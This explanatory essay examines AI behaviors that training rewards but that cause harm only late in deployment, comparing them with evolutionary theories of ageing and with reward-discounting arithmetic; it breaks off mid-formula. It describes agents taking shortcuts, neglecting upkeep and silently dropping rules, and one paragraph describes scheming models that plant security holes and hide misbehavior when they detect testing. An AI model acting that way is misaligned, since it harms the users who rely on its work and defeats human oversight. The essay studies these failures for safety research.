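# Behaviors rewarded in training that cause harm only late in long deployments

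## What counts as harm that arrives late

Late-onset harm in an AI system is harm that appears only after the system has run for longer than its training or testing covered. Suppose a software company uses an AI assistant to work through its tickets, which are requests to fix a bug or add a feature. In training, the assistant's developer rewarded it for closing tickets quickly but not for upkeep, so it learned to leave outdated instructions as they are and put off updating the outside software components that the company's code relies on. For months, the assistant closes tickets on time. Then one of those components stops working with the rest of the code and the billing service goes down, although no single ticket caused the failure.

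The company is imaginary, but researchers have observed parts of this problem in real projects. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studies the instruction files that programmers leave in a code repository for AI coding assistants to read at the start of each session. In one project, pyflow, the file gives a command for running certain tests. The maintainers moved those tests to another folder in July 2026 and never corrected the line. The researchers had two models fix bugs in pyflow and two other projects, in 732 runs, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or deleted. The assistants fixed the bug in nearly every run. In pyflow they followed the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs, and one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, needed about two extra actions per run, a third more than with the corrected line. The researchers detected no extra effort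 in the other two projects. No assistant made the one-line edit needed to correct the file, so every later session that needs the line can require the same extra work.

That is a small harm, but the neglect persisted despite a nearly perfect success rate. The experiment did not examine how the models came to behave this way, so it does not establish whether reward taught the neglect. An assistant might leave the file alone simply because nobody asked it to edit it.

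### Training by reward

An AI model of this kind is a large network of simple units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what the model does with an input. Developers first adjust the weights while running a very large amount of text and other data through the network, then refine the result. Much of the refining is reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalizing it for undesirable ones. The reward is a number, and an algorithm changes the weights to make whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely.

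An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, such as opening a file, running a test, or editing a line. An episode is one training attempt, from its start until its reward becomes final. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the episode ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a turn limit. Automatic tests then check the environment's final state, and the attempt scores 1 or 0. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also assumes that the only reward comes at the end.

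Developers commonly have the model try the same task several times, give each attempt a single score, and compare the scores. *TRACE* (2026) points out that this comparison can rank a successful attempt above a failed one, but cannot separate the useful actions from the redundant or harmful ones within an attempt. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) notes, for example, that the software around an agent often responds to a malformed command with a hint that helps the agent recover. If the attempt then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed command along with everything else in the attempt.

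The ticket assistant's neglect could spread in the same way, because the scoring never rewards correcting the wrong instructions and sometimes penalizes it. An attempt that fixes the bug normally scores 1 whether or not it also corrects the instructions. Correcting them lowers the score if the extra work runs into the turn limit or the developer rewards speed.

### What changes in deployment

Deployment means putting the finished system to its intended use. The model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, but its surroundings change. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which holds its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. When a long job fills the window, the surrounding software may replace the contents with a summary, which developers call compaction. *Context engineering* (He, 2026),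 a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes compaction and a second remedy, in which the agent writes notes to outside storage and reads them back in a later session. These notes are part of the agent's persistent state, which is everything that carries over from earlier work, including files, code and conversation history.

Training and testing mostly leave persistent state out. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, observe that developers usually build and evaluate agents as systems that receive a task, act, return a result and reset. An agent can alter a good deal before any reward arrives, as Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentJet*, a paper on training software. If the environment resets at the end of the episode, those alterations vanish with it. In deployment they stay, and an agent's change to a code base becomes the starting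 point of its next task, which is the situation that Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*

Training and deployment are not fully separate phases. Developers gather feedback after release and often fine-tune the model again, so a consequence that first appears in use can still affect later training. "Late" therefore has to mean too late to affect training, rather than simply after release.

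### Three conditions

Plenty of harm arrives late for uninteresting reasons. The subject here is the narrower class that meets all of these conditions:

1. The behavior raised reward in training.
2. Its harm falls beyond the training horizon, the longest delay after an action at which a consequence can still change the reward.
3. The same learned disposition causes both the reward and the harm.

To count, a behavior must have raised reward, meaning it scored better than what the model would otherwise have done. Appearing during training is not enough. The natural evidence is that the behavior becomes more frequent as reward training proceeds, and that it increases less, or not at all, when the developer changes what is rewarded.

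The training horizon may differ from what developers call an episode. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The "intuitive episode" is any natural-looking unit that developers reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, that stretch cannot exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect how the weights were updated. It may be far shorter, but it may also be longer than the developers intended. Carlsmith warns that going back to edit the reward for an old episode can in effect extend it. Suppose the ticket assistant's developer cancels the reward for a fix whenever the bug returns within 30 days. The training horizon is then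 at least 30 days, even if the working session lasts ten minutes.

A human reviewer might see that the assistant has skipped an update, expect trouble, and immediately give the attempt a lower score. Carlsmith leaves such predictions out of the incentivized episode, which covers only consequences that have actually occurred and then affected training. The training horizon follows the same rule. So training can discourage skipping the update because a reviewer expects an outage, even if that outage would come five months later, beyond the horizon. In that case, skipping the update did not raise reward, so the case falls outside the definition.

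The last condition is that the early success and the late harm come from the same disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The ticket assistant's tendency to do only what closes the ticket produces both its speed and its neglect. If the speed came instead from skillful searching of the code, and the outage from a misread configuration file, the early success and the late failure would have separate causes. Training the tendency away could distinguish the two cases, because if it is the common cause, both the speed advantage and the later failures should shrink. This is probably the hardest condition to establish, since it requires control over training as well as runs long enough for the harm to appear.

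This definition is much narrower than that of Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), who use "delayed harm" in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* for any harm whose cause has a non-immediate impact. They stress that low-stakes decisions can add up to destructive outcomes, and they cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Their term applies whether or not anyone rewarded the behavior that caused the harm.

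### Four look-alikes

Some failures appear late only because the situation that triggers them arises late. AI systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the ticket assistant serves an English-speaking office for a year and the company then opens a branch in Georgia, the assistant might handle tickets in Georgian badly. Those errors would come from having seen little Georgian in training, not from being rewarded for them. A fresh copy of the assistant would do just as badly with a Georgian ticket on its first day, and the error rate would be about the same before and after reward training. With neglected upkeep, by contrast, a fresh copy skips the upkeep on its first day but the damage takes months to follow, and the skipping became more common as reward training went on.

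Drift is a gradual change in behavior during deployment, whatever its cause. Events in deployment can cause drift that resembles the late harm of a rewarded behavior, even when no training reward contributed to it. Anand (2026), in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, imagines an agent that checks business records for days. The records crowd the starting rules out of its context window, the agent continues without them and raises no alarm, and an internal audit finds the gap weeks later. Compaction can do similar damage because a summary, which He calls "lossy by design", may drop a detail that turns out to matter later. Stored notes carry the opposite risk. Ding and colleagues describe how a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search retrieves it more strongly.

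One can test for drift by restoring the original instructions and clearing the accumulated notes. An agent that has merely drifted should then behave as it did at the start, but the ticket assistant would go on skipping upkeep.

A reset does not settle every case, however. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared the limit of its context window, and that engineers dealt with this by adding context resets. The filling window evidently triggered the behavior, but training could still have rewarded the underlying disposition, and the engineers' account does not trace its origin. Finding out would require comparing versions of the model from before and after reward training, each with a nearly full window.

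A long run also gives a small, constant risk more chances to cause harm. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting the wrong file on each task will probably do so within its first two thousand tasks, and the accident may well come late even if nothing has worsened. Such a risk can be recognized by its flat hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a first failure at a given step, when none has happened yet, stays the same throughout the run. Two thousand fresh copies doing one task each would delete about as many wrong files as one copy doing two thousand tasks, but they would cause no outages from neglected upkeep, because neglect takes time to build up.

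Rare harm from a risky shortcut resembles harm that arrives late, because training can reward the behavior that causes either one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security research, observes that an agent may complete a task while taking unnecessary risks, and that standard measures of success will not penalize it. But a wrongly deleted file can spoil the same episode in which the agent deletes it. Such harm occurs within the training horizon, and training misses it because it is rare.

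Finally, a system might wait on purpose. *Scheming AIs* uses the term "schemers" for models that have goals extending past the episode and perform well in training to gain power later. Such a model might plant a security hole in the code it writes and leave it unused until an attempt to escape human control looked likely to succeed. Its timing would depend on opportunity and hardly at all on the length of the run, so a fresh copy with convincing evidence that nobody was watching should misbehave on its first day. The ticket assistant, by contrast, skips upkeep whether or not anyone is watching. Producing convincing evidence is difficult because models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a schemer would have a strong incentive to look for the difference.

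### The comparison with ageing

Rewarded behaviors that cause harm late resemble traits described in evolutionary explanations of aging, though this is an analogy and not an established theory of AI. The force of selection, which is how much a change in survival or fertility at a given age alters an organism's fitness, weakens with age, much as a consequence loses its influence on reward once it falls beyond the training horizon. In antagonistic pleiotropy, one gene is beneficial early in life and harmful later, and the AI counterpart is a single learned behavior with both effects. In mutation accumulation, harmful genes that act late build up because selection is too weak to remove them, even if they have no early benefit. The closest match in AI is a flaw that training never affected.

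Dan Hendrycks applies evolution to AI much more literally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection would act on a population of competing AI systems, because such a population would meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's general conditions for selection. The comparison with ageing can apply to a single model from a single training run, without a population or competition between systems. Carlsmith also reasons from evolution, but calls his use of it a loose analogy. He notes that evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn what to value, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights directly. That difference also matters for the comparison with ageing.

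## Why natural selection tolerates harm in old age

Biologists define ageing as a decline in survival and fertility that begins in adulthood. It is a puzzle for evolutionary theory because an animal that kept its youthful survival and fertility should leave more descendants than one that lost them. In 1881 the German biologist August Weismann proposed that ageing evolved for the good of the species because it removed worn-out individuals and made room for healthy ones. Later biologists dismissed the idea, mostly because it relied on selection between groups (Giaimo 2021, *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*).

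The explanations that replaced Weismann's rely only on selection between individuals. When a gene does harm late in life, many of its carriers have died of something else before then, and the survivors have had most of their offspring. The harm therefore has little effect on how many descendants the carriers leave, so selection against the gene is weak.

### Medawar and Williams

The biologist Peter Medawar gave the first extended version of this argument in 1952. Austad and Hoffman (2018), in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, trace it to a comparison with Huntington's disease, an inherited and always fatal disease of the nervous system. Its symptoms usually start during or after the child-bearing years, so carriers often pass the gene on before they fall ill. Medawar reasoned that the same must hold for many lesser harms. New mutations arise constantly and more are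 harmful than helpful, so harmful ones that act only late in life can build up over the generations, a process called mutation accumulation.

In 1957 the American biologist George Williams developed the idea of antagonistic pleiotropy, which Medawar had mentioned only in passing. Williams imagined a gene that helps to calcify a growing animal's bones and later calcifies its arteries. Selection can favor such a gene despite the later damage because selection is stronger early in life. He thought a second gene could evolve to suppress the damage to the arteries, but probably never completely, because selection for suppression would also be weak. Maklakov and Chapman (2019) describe both the selection for the harmful gene and the incomplete suppression in *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs*.

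Mutation accumulation and antagonistic pleiotropy may both occur in the same species, but they produce different patterns of ageing across species. Austad and Hoffman argue that, because mutations are random, each lineage should have its own collection of late-acting faults if mutation accumulation is the main cause of ageing. Antagonistic pleiotropy requires biological processes that help early in life and harm later. If there are only a few such processes, distantly related species should age in similar ways.

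### Hamilton's formula

William Hamilton, another British biologist, put the argument into mathematics in 1966. He began with the Euler–Lotka equation, which connects survival and fertility at each age to the growth of a population:

Σ e⁻ʳˣ l(x) m(x) = 1

Here Σ is a sum over all ages x, l(x) is the fraction of newborns that survive to age x, and m(x) is the average number of offspring an individual has at that age. The population's growth rate, r, is the value that makes the sum equal 1 for a given schedule of survival and fertility. In a growing population, the factor e⁻ʳˣ gives later offspring less weight because each is a smaller share of a larger population. A discount factor similarly reduces the weight of delayed reward in reinforcement learning.

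Hamilton treated r as the measure of fitness and calculated how much it would respond to a small change at a single age a. That response is the force of selection. Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, give his results in a year-by-year form:

- Force of selection on fertility at age a = e⁻ʳᵃ l(a) / T
- Force of selection on survival from age a to the next = (1/T) Σ e⁻ʳˣ l(x) m(x), summed over all ages x greater than a

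Here T is the generation time, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. The force on fertility falls with age because fewer individuals are still alive, unless the population is shrinking fast enough to offset this. The force on survival falls because the sum includes only future offspring, and each year of breeding removes that year's offspring from it.

### A gene that kills at 20

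A simple case shows how this works. Suppose an organism reproduces without a mate. Its chance of surviving each year is 0.8, and from age 1 it has an average of 0.25 offspring a year. The population is stable, so r is 0, and a newborn can expect to leave one offspring over its lifetime:

0.25 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 0.25 × 4 = 1

This organism does not age, since its survival and fertility are the same every year, but the force of selection still falls as it gets older. Its generation time is 5 years, and both of Hamilton's expressions equal 0.8ᵃ / 5 at age a, which shrinks by a fifth with each year. Only about 1.2% of newborns reach age 20, so a change in fertility at that age has about one-seventieth of the effect of the same change at age 1.

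Now suppose a new gene raises fertility at age 1 by 10%, from 0.25 to 0.275. Since 80% of newborns reach that age, the gene adds 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02 to lifetime offspring. It also kills every carrier just before it would breed at age 20. That removes all the offspring a carrier would have had from then on:

0.25 × (0.8²⁰ + 0.8²¹ + …) = 0.014

Carriers leave about 1.006 offspring on average, compared with 1 for the rest of the population, so the gene spreads even though it kills everyone who lives long enough. If it killed at age 15 instead, the loss would be 0.044, carriers would leave only 0.976 offspring, and selection would remove the gene. The minimum age of death at which the gene can still spread is between 18 and 19.

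Real differences in the force of selection between ages can be larger. *Age, stage and senescence in plants* cites calculations for various organisms in which the force varied by many orders of magnitude.

The same arithmetic applies to mutation accumulation. A gene that killed at 20 and had no early benefit would still reduce its carriers' offspring by 1.4%, and selection could remove it from a large population. If it killed at 40, the reduction would be less than 0.02%. With so small a disadvantage, genetic drift (random change in how common a gene is) can matter more than selection, especially in a small population. *Longevity and the drift barrier* (Lehtonen, 2020) includes this limit on selection, which Hamilton's mathematics leaves out, in a model of Medawar's argument. The model approximately explains typical maximum lifespans.

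### Kirkwood's disposable soma

In 1977 the British biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed that ageing results from how the body divides its energy. The soma is the whole body apart from the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Repairing the soma takes energy that could otherwise go to growth and reproduction. If a predator or an infection will probably kill an animal within a few years, it will usually leave more offspring by using energy for growth and reproduction than for repairs that would keep its body sound for decades. Selection therefore favors enough repair for the time the animal is likely to survive, and unrepaired damage builds up.

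Biologists often list the disposable soma as a third theory beside the other two, but Maklakov and Chapman treat it as one physiological account of how antagonistic pleiotropy could work. Kirkwood attributes the late harm to repairs the body never made, whereas in Williams's example it comes from a useful process that continues too long.

Ageing may not require a division between soma and germ line. *Senescence* (Roper, Capdevila and Salguero-Gómez, 2021) cites a thought experiment about an organism made entirely of germ cells. It would still face some risk of death each year, so selection on it would weaken with age. Some bacteria that divide unequally also age, although they have no separate germ line. On this view, ageing requires a difference between parent and offspring.

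### Fruit flies bred late in life

If ageing evolves because selection is weak late in life, strengthening late selection should postpone ageing. From the 1980s, researchers tested this on fruit flies by choosing the age of the parents. *Genetic, Environmental, and Stochastic Components of Lifespan Variability* describes breeding the next generation from eggs laid either by young flies (3 to 10 days old) or by old ones (4 to 8 weeks old). In the old-parent groups, flies that died or became infertile before that age left no descendants.

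Both theories predict that a population bred from older parents will evolve a longer lifespan. Antagonistic pleiotropy also predicts that its members will do worse early in life, because selection will have removed genes that are beneficial at that age.

One of these experiments, which Leo Luckinbill and colleagues first described in 1984, continued for more than 35 years. Fabian, Garschall and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila*, compared four of its late-bred lines with two control lines after at least 144 generations. The late-bred flies lived about 40–50% longer and laid fewer eggs early in life. *Transposable Element Landscape in Drosophila Populations Selected for Longevity* draws on four such experiments, lasting from 50 to about 170 generations. Late breeding increased lifespan by 8% to 74%, and the late-bred flies again reproduced less early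 in life.

A larger recent experiment did not find the drop in early fertility that earlier experiments found. Gamboa-Santarosa, Crestani and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel adaptive responses to postponed reproduction increase lifespan and immune defense*, kept ten fly populations on a 14-day generation and gradually moved ten others to 70 days. After 20 generations of selection, the late-bred flies lived longer and laid more eggs at every age. The only disadvantage the researchers detected was slower development, which might matter in the wild. They suggest that the yeast in the flies' food may have hidden a drop in early fertility.

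Every experiment produced longer lives, which is strong evidence that selection late in life affects ageing. The early disadvantage is less consistent, and may affect development instead of fertility. Even where it appears, these experiments cannot show that a single gene causes both effects. Fabian and colleagues found that the late-bred and control flies differed in 868 genes.

### Single genes with both effects

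No gene of the kind Williams imagined was known in 1957. Researchers have since found hundreds that lengthen an animal's life in the laboratory when its activity is altered. If Williams was right, the normal versions of these genes should have some advantage early in life, which the altered animals would lose. Austad and Hoffman list examples from worms, flies and mice:

| Animal | Altered gene | Increase in lifespan | Early cost |
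|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | *daf-2* | 100% | Less early reproduction |
| Roundworm | *age-1* | 65% | Less resistance to starvation |
| Fruit fly | *chico* | 50% | Sterility |
| Fruit fly | *InR* | 85% | Sterility |
| Mouse | *prop-1* | 50% | Sterility |
| Mouse | *p66shc* | 35% | Lower fertility and poorer maternal care |

The worm gene *daf-2* encodes a receptor for insulin-like hormones. Worms with a weakened copy live twice as long as normal worms but have 18–23% fewer offspring. The loss comes early in life, when selection is strong. When researchers kept the long-lived worms together with normal ones, the long-lived strain died out within four generations, or within three when the food supply was irregular.

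The mouse gene *p66shc* is a weaker case. A later study could not reproduce the longer lifespan first reported in mice without the gene, although these mice do resist obesity and artery disease. Researchers released mice with and without the gene into a large outdoor enclosure in Russia for 13 months. The normal mice nearly tripled in number, while those without the gene fell to about a quarter of their starting number.

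Austad and Hoffman conclude that antagonistic pleiotropy is very common and perhaps universal. The evidence that it is universal is weaker, because several long-lived fly mutants show no loss of fertility and many studies that reported longer life did not measure reproduction or development. Austad and Hoffman expect researchers would find other disadvantages early in life if they looked, which is plausible but not yet shown. The recurrence of insulin-related genes in worms and flies does fit their argument that antagonistic pleiotropy should produce similar ageing in different species.

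The *daf-2* gene is also a problem for Kirkwood's account. In an experiment that Maklakov and Chapman describe, researchers reduced the gene's activity at different stages of a worm's life. Worms treated from the egg or early larval stage lived longer but had fewer early offspring. Worms treated only after they matured lived just as long and lost no fertility. If longer life always required energy taken from reproduction, the second group should have had fewer offspring too. Maklakov and Chapman infer that the normal level of *daf-2* activity helps worms develop but harms them in adulthood, much like Williams's calcium gene. They acknowledge that the treated worms might still do worse in untested environments.

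### Evidence in humans

Researchers can't breed humans for late reproduction, so the human evidence is less direct. In *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases*, Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues (2025) used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. They tested whether 209 genetic variants associated with age at first menstruation and 33 associated with age at first birth were also linked to health later in life.

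Genetic variants linked to later reproduction were also linked to longer-lived parents, less frailty and a lower risk of several diseases. The odds ratio was 0.89 for type 2 diabetes with a later first birth and 0.90 for late-onset Alzheimer's disease with later first menstruation, where 1 would mean no difference. Osteoporosis was an exception and was slightly more common with later first menstruation.

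The researchers then checked for the pattern in the health records of nearly 200,000 women in the UK Biobank, a medical database. They compared women who first menstruated before 11 and gave birth before 21 with women who first menstruated at 13–14 and gave birth at 26–30. The early group had 1.9 times the odds of diabetes, 1.8 times the odds of heart failure and 4.4 times the odds of obesity.

Body weight accounts for part of this. When the researchers removed the variants associated with body mass index, the genetic link to heart failure disappeared. Women with three births were the most likely to reach 80, with 1.8 times the odds of women with none, so the study doesn't support a simple rule that each child shortens its mother's life. However, healthier women may be more likely to have three children.

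The study links early reproduction with late disease, but it does not test whether the variants increased the number of surviving descendants, so the early benefit that antagonistic pleiotropy requires is not established. The method also assumes that the variants affect disease only through the timing of reproduction, and the researchers report signs that this assumption failed in some of their analyses.

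In *Genes that improved fitness also cost modern humans*, Byars and Voskarides (2019) named several human genes that may help people reproduce but harm them later in life. They disagreed with Austad and Hoffman, who had written in 2018 that no compelling human example was known. Genes linked to coronary artery disease, for example, are unusually likely to also be linked to having more children. Another candidate is the ε4 version of the *APOE* gene, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease after 60. Some studies have found that young carriers do better on tests of memory and attention, but this doesn't show that they have more children.

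### Extra deaths and crowding

Williams also predicted that species with high adult death rates should age faster, because if predators kill most adults young, few remain to suffer from late-acting genes. Hamilton's formula does not imply this, at least when the extra deaths strike all ages equally.

Suppose a new predator cuts yearly survival for the organism in the example from 0.8 to 0.6 at every age. Far fewer individuals now reach 20, but the population also shrinks by a quarter each year, so an offspring born late makes up a larger share of the population. The two effects cancel exactly. Because e⁻ʳˣ l(x) is still 0.8ˣ, the gene that kills at 20 still spreads and the one that kills at 15 still does not.

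A population that shrinks by a quarter each year soon disappears, however, so in any lasting population something must make up for the extra deaths. Dańko and colleagues show that the outcome depends on what makes up for them. If less crowding improves survival by the same proportion at every age, yearly survival in the example returns to 0.8 and selection on the gene is unchanged. If the survivors instead find more food and have more offspring, survival stays at 0.6 and fertility of about 0.67 a year keeps the population stable. The 10% bonus at age 1 then adds 0.04 to expected lifetime offspring, while death at 15 removes less than 0.001. The gene that failed before now spreads, and so would one that killed at 8. Dańko and colleagues consider crowding that affects all ages equally to be rare in nature, so on their account Williams's prediction should often hold.

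Some observations are consistent with his view. Austad and Hoffman describe an experiment in which researchers exposed one group of fruit flies to a higher random risk of death than another for 60 generations. The high-mortality flies evolved shorter lives and matured earlier. Mainland opossums differed in much the same way from opossums on an island without predators.

The age at which the risk of death falls also affects how ageing evolves. Lenart, Psalmon and Towbin (2025), in *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging*, simulated populations of 10,000 individuals whose risk of death dropped by 20% from a chosen age onwards. Compared with a population without the drop, ageing evolved to be faster if the drop came early in life and slower if it came late. The effect usually reversed near the age of first reproduction. Better survival early in life makes the whole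 population grow faster, which reduces the relative advantage of living longer.

### Where selection may not weaken

A more basic objection is that the force of selection need not decline with age. Hamilton assumed that a gene adds a fixed amount to fertility and multiplies survival by a fixed proportion. The biologist Annette Baudisch showed that under other, equally plausible assumptions, the force of selection can rise over some ages. Suppose a gene increases fertility by 10% at one age, in a species whose fertility grows by half each year while the animal is still growing. If yearly survival is 0.8, selection on the gene during those years is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as strong for each year later that it acts. *Senescence, trait parameterization and (st)age-specific forces of selection* (Bahry, 2022) traces a disagreement between two standard formulas to the same choice of assumptions, since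 one assumes that genes multiply survival and the other that they add to it.

Many species seem to escape ageing. Roper and colleagues examined population data for 80 animal and 395 plant species. In 59 of the animal species, the risk of death changed little with age after maturity, and in 98% of the plant species it did not increase substantially. They explain that age matters less than size or stage of life in many of these species. A turtle or tree that keeps growing may have far more offspring when it is old, which keeps selection on its survival strong.

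These figures come partly from models that group individuals by stage and then work out the effect of age. Roper and colleagues themselves consider long studies of known individuals the best evidence, and most such studies are of birds and mammals. Austad and Hoffman cite dozens of field studies that found ageing in wild animals. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if ageing is common in mammals and much less common in plants and corals.

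In *The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves*, Giaimo and Traulsen (2022) modelled how survival and fertility evolve when selection can either strengthen or weaken with age. Populations could pass through a state in which selection strengthened with age, but ageing was the only stable outcome. They conclude that the decline in selection Hamilton described is a result of the evolution of ageing, not its cause as the classic theory holds. However, the model assumes that each gene acts at only one age, so it excludes the trade-offs between early and late life that Williams and Kirkwood described. Giaimo and Traulsen suspect that such trade-offs allow some species to remain free of ageing.

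## How training weighs early and late consequences

A consequence affects what a model learns from reward only if it changes the reward. Later rewards can count for less, as later offspring do in Hamilton's formula, and rewards after the episode ends don't count at all. We can therefore calculate when training will encourage a behavior that does more harm than good.

### The weighting formula

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its attempts earn as much total reward as possible on average. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of these methods for language models, define the total as a discounted sum. Counting from the moment of an action, it has this form:

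total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward t steps after the action, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, early and late rewards count equally. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The sum stops when the episode ends. If episodes vary in length, a late reward counts only in the attempts that last long enough to reach it. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, show that the expected total then gives each step a weight equal to the chance that the episode lasts that long. Combining this with discounting gives the weight of a consequence at delay t:

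weight = γᵗ × chance that the episode is still running after t steps

Beyond the longest possible episode, the weight is zero.

Discounting and random endings can have the same effect. If an episode has a 5% chance of ending at each step, the chance that it is still running after t steps is 0.95ᵗ. In an endless episode, a discount factor of 0.95 would give the same weight to a reward t steps away. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats a discount factor of 1 − 1/T as an expected lifetime of about T steps. By that rule, 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps and 0.99 to about 100.

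The formula assumes that the agent's behavior does not affect when the episode ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that treating random endings as a discount may be inaccurate when behavior does affect the ending. AI agents often control the ending by signaling that they have finished, as in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026). An agent that finishes sooner keeps some of the later consequences of its actions out of the score.

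### One score at the end

Nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1, according to Yang and colleagues, and many give a single reward at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assigns the whole reward to the last token of the episode (a token is a word or part of one) and a value of zero to anything after the end.

In this arrangement, a discount factor below 1 would shrink the whole reward according to the length of the episode, rather than reduce the weight of late harm in particular. At 0.99, a correct answer would be worth 0.37 if it took 100 steps and 0.14 if it took 200, so Yang and colleagues suggest discounting as a possible way to keep answers short. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that discounting a single final reward does not change which behavior scores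 best if all episodes have the same length. If episodes can end early, discounting favors quicker success. According to the paper, a discount factor of about 0.9995 or higher keeps this distortion within 5 percentage points for episodes of up to 100 steps.

When an episode gets one undiscounted score, harm counts only if it appears by the final check. In a 100-turn episode, a mistake on turn 3 that makes the tests fail at the end counts in full despite the long delay, but a mistake on turn 99 that would cause a failure on turn 101 doesn't count at all.

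Published limits on episode length are often low. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives agents at most 50 turns in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and 15 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Coding agents have up to 75 tool-using turns per task in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) and 100 in *Arctic-SWE*. Both coding setups train small research models, and large AI companies may use much longer episodes.

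An episode can also outlast the context window. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) applies one score to everything an agent writes during an episode, including text from before each compaction. If a summary drops a detail and that makes a later answer wrong, training can discourage that way of summarizing.

### A shortcut that pays for 54 steps

Suppose a coding agent can take a shortcut at the start of a job. The shortcut raises its reward by 1 at once, but causes extra work that costs 0.2 at each step from 51 to 200. Skipping the shortcut scores 0. Over the full run, the later costs come to 150 × 0.2 = 30, so taking the shortcut yields −29. Whether training encourages it depends on the cut-off and the discount factor:

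| Last step that counts | Discount factor | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | +1 |
| 54 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 55 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | −9 |
| 200 | 1 | −29 |
| 200 | 0.95 | about +0.7 |
| 200 | 0.99 | about −8.3 |

The undiscounted rows also apply to a single final score that adds up the gains and costs so far.

If training stops at step 50, it counts all of the shortcut's gain and none of its harm. Stopping four steps later reduces the shortcut's net value but leaves it positive. At step 55, five steps of harm cancel the gain, and stopping any later discourages the shortcut.

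In the last two rows, no cut-off excludes any of the harm, but the result still depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, the first harm counts for only 7% of its size, and later harms count for even less. At 0.99, the first harm counts for 60%. The shortcut breaks even at a discount factor of about 0.966.

Discounting also limits how much harm a cut-off can leave out. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses such a limit to set the length of its training episodes. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.95, harm of 0.2 a step starting at step 51 would total at most 0.29 even if it continued forever, so it could never cancel a gain of 1. With a discount factor of 1 there is no limit, and a cut-off can leave out any amount of harm.

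Average episode length can be misleading when episodes vary in length. Suppose nine in ten stop at step 20 and the tenth runs to step 200. The average is 38 steps, and if every episode had that length, training would encourage the shortcut. But one episode in ten includes the full cost of 30, so the shortcut's expected value is 1 − 3 = −2, and training should discourage it. Mandal and colleagues also warn that substituting the average length fails when a few episodes are extremely long. A small share of long episodes can therefore reverse the effect of training, provided that training includes enough of them to distinguish the pattern from chance.

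The timing of the shortcut also matters. If the harm always begins 51 steps after the agent takes the shortcut, then none of the harm from a shortcut at step 150 of a 200-step episode is counted. Even training on 200-step episodes would reward shortcuts from step 146 onward if the agent can tell how much time is left. If it can't, and takes shortcuts equally often throughout the episode, their average value is about −10 and training discourages them overall.

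### Harm that training ignores and harm that it favors

The same reasoning applies to any behavior whose harm comes late. Let b be the change in reward that the behavior causes before the cut-off, and c the harm it causes afterwards. The behavior's full value is b − c, but only b affects training.

The counterpart of mutation accumulation is the case where b is zero and the harm does not affect training. Without its immediate gain, the shortcut would be worth −30 over the full run but 0 in training that stops at step 50, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it directly. How often the model took the shortcut would depend on what it had learned from text, on chance, and on side effects of training for other things.

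If b is positive, training favors the behavior no matter how large c is. This case corresponds to antagonistic pleiotropy, and it is the only one of the two that meets the definition of a rewarded behavior with late-onset harm.

A simple model of learning makes the difference clearer. Suppose a model takes the shortcut with probability p, and training adjusts a single number that controls p through an S-shaped curve. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the average adjustment is proportional to:

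p × (1 − p) × b

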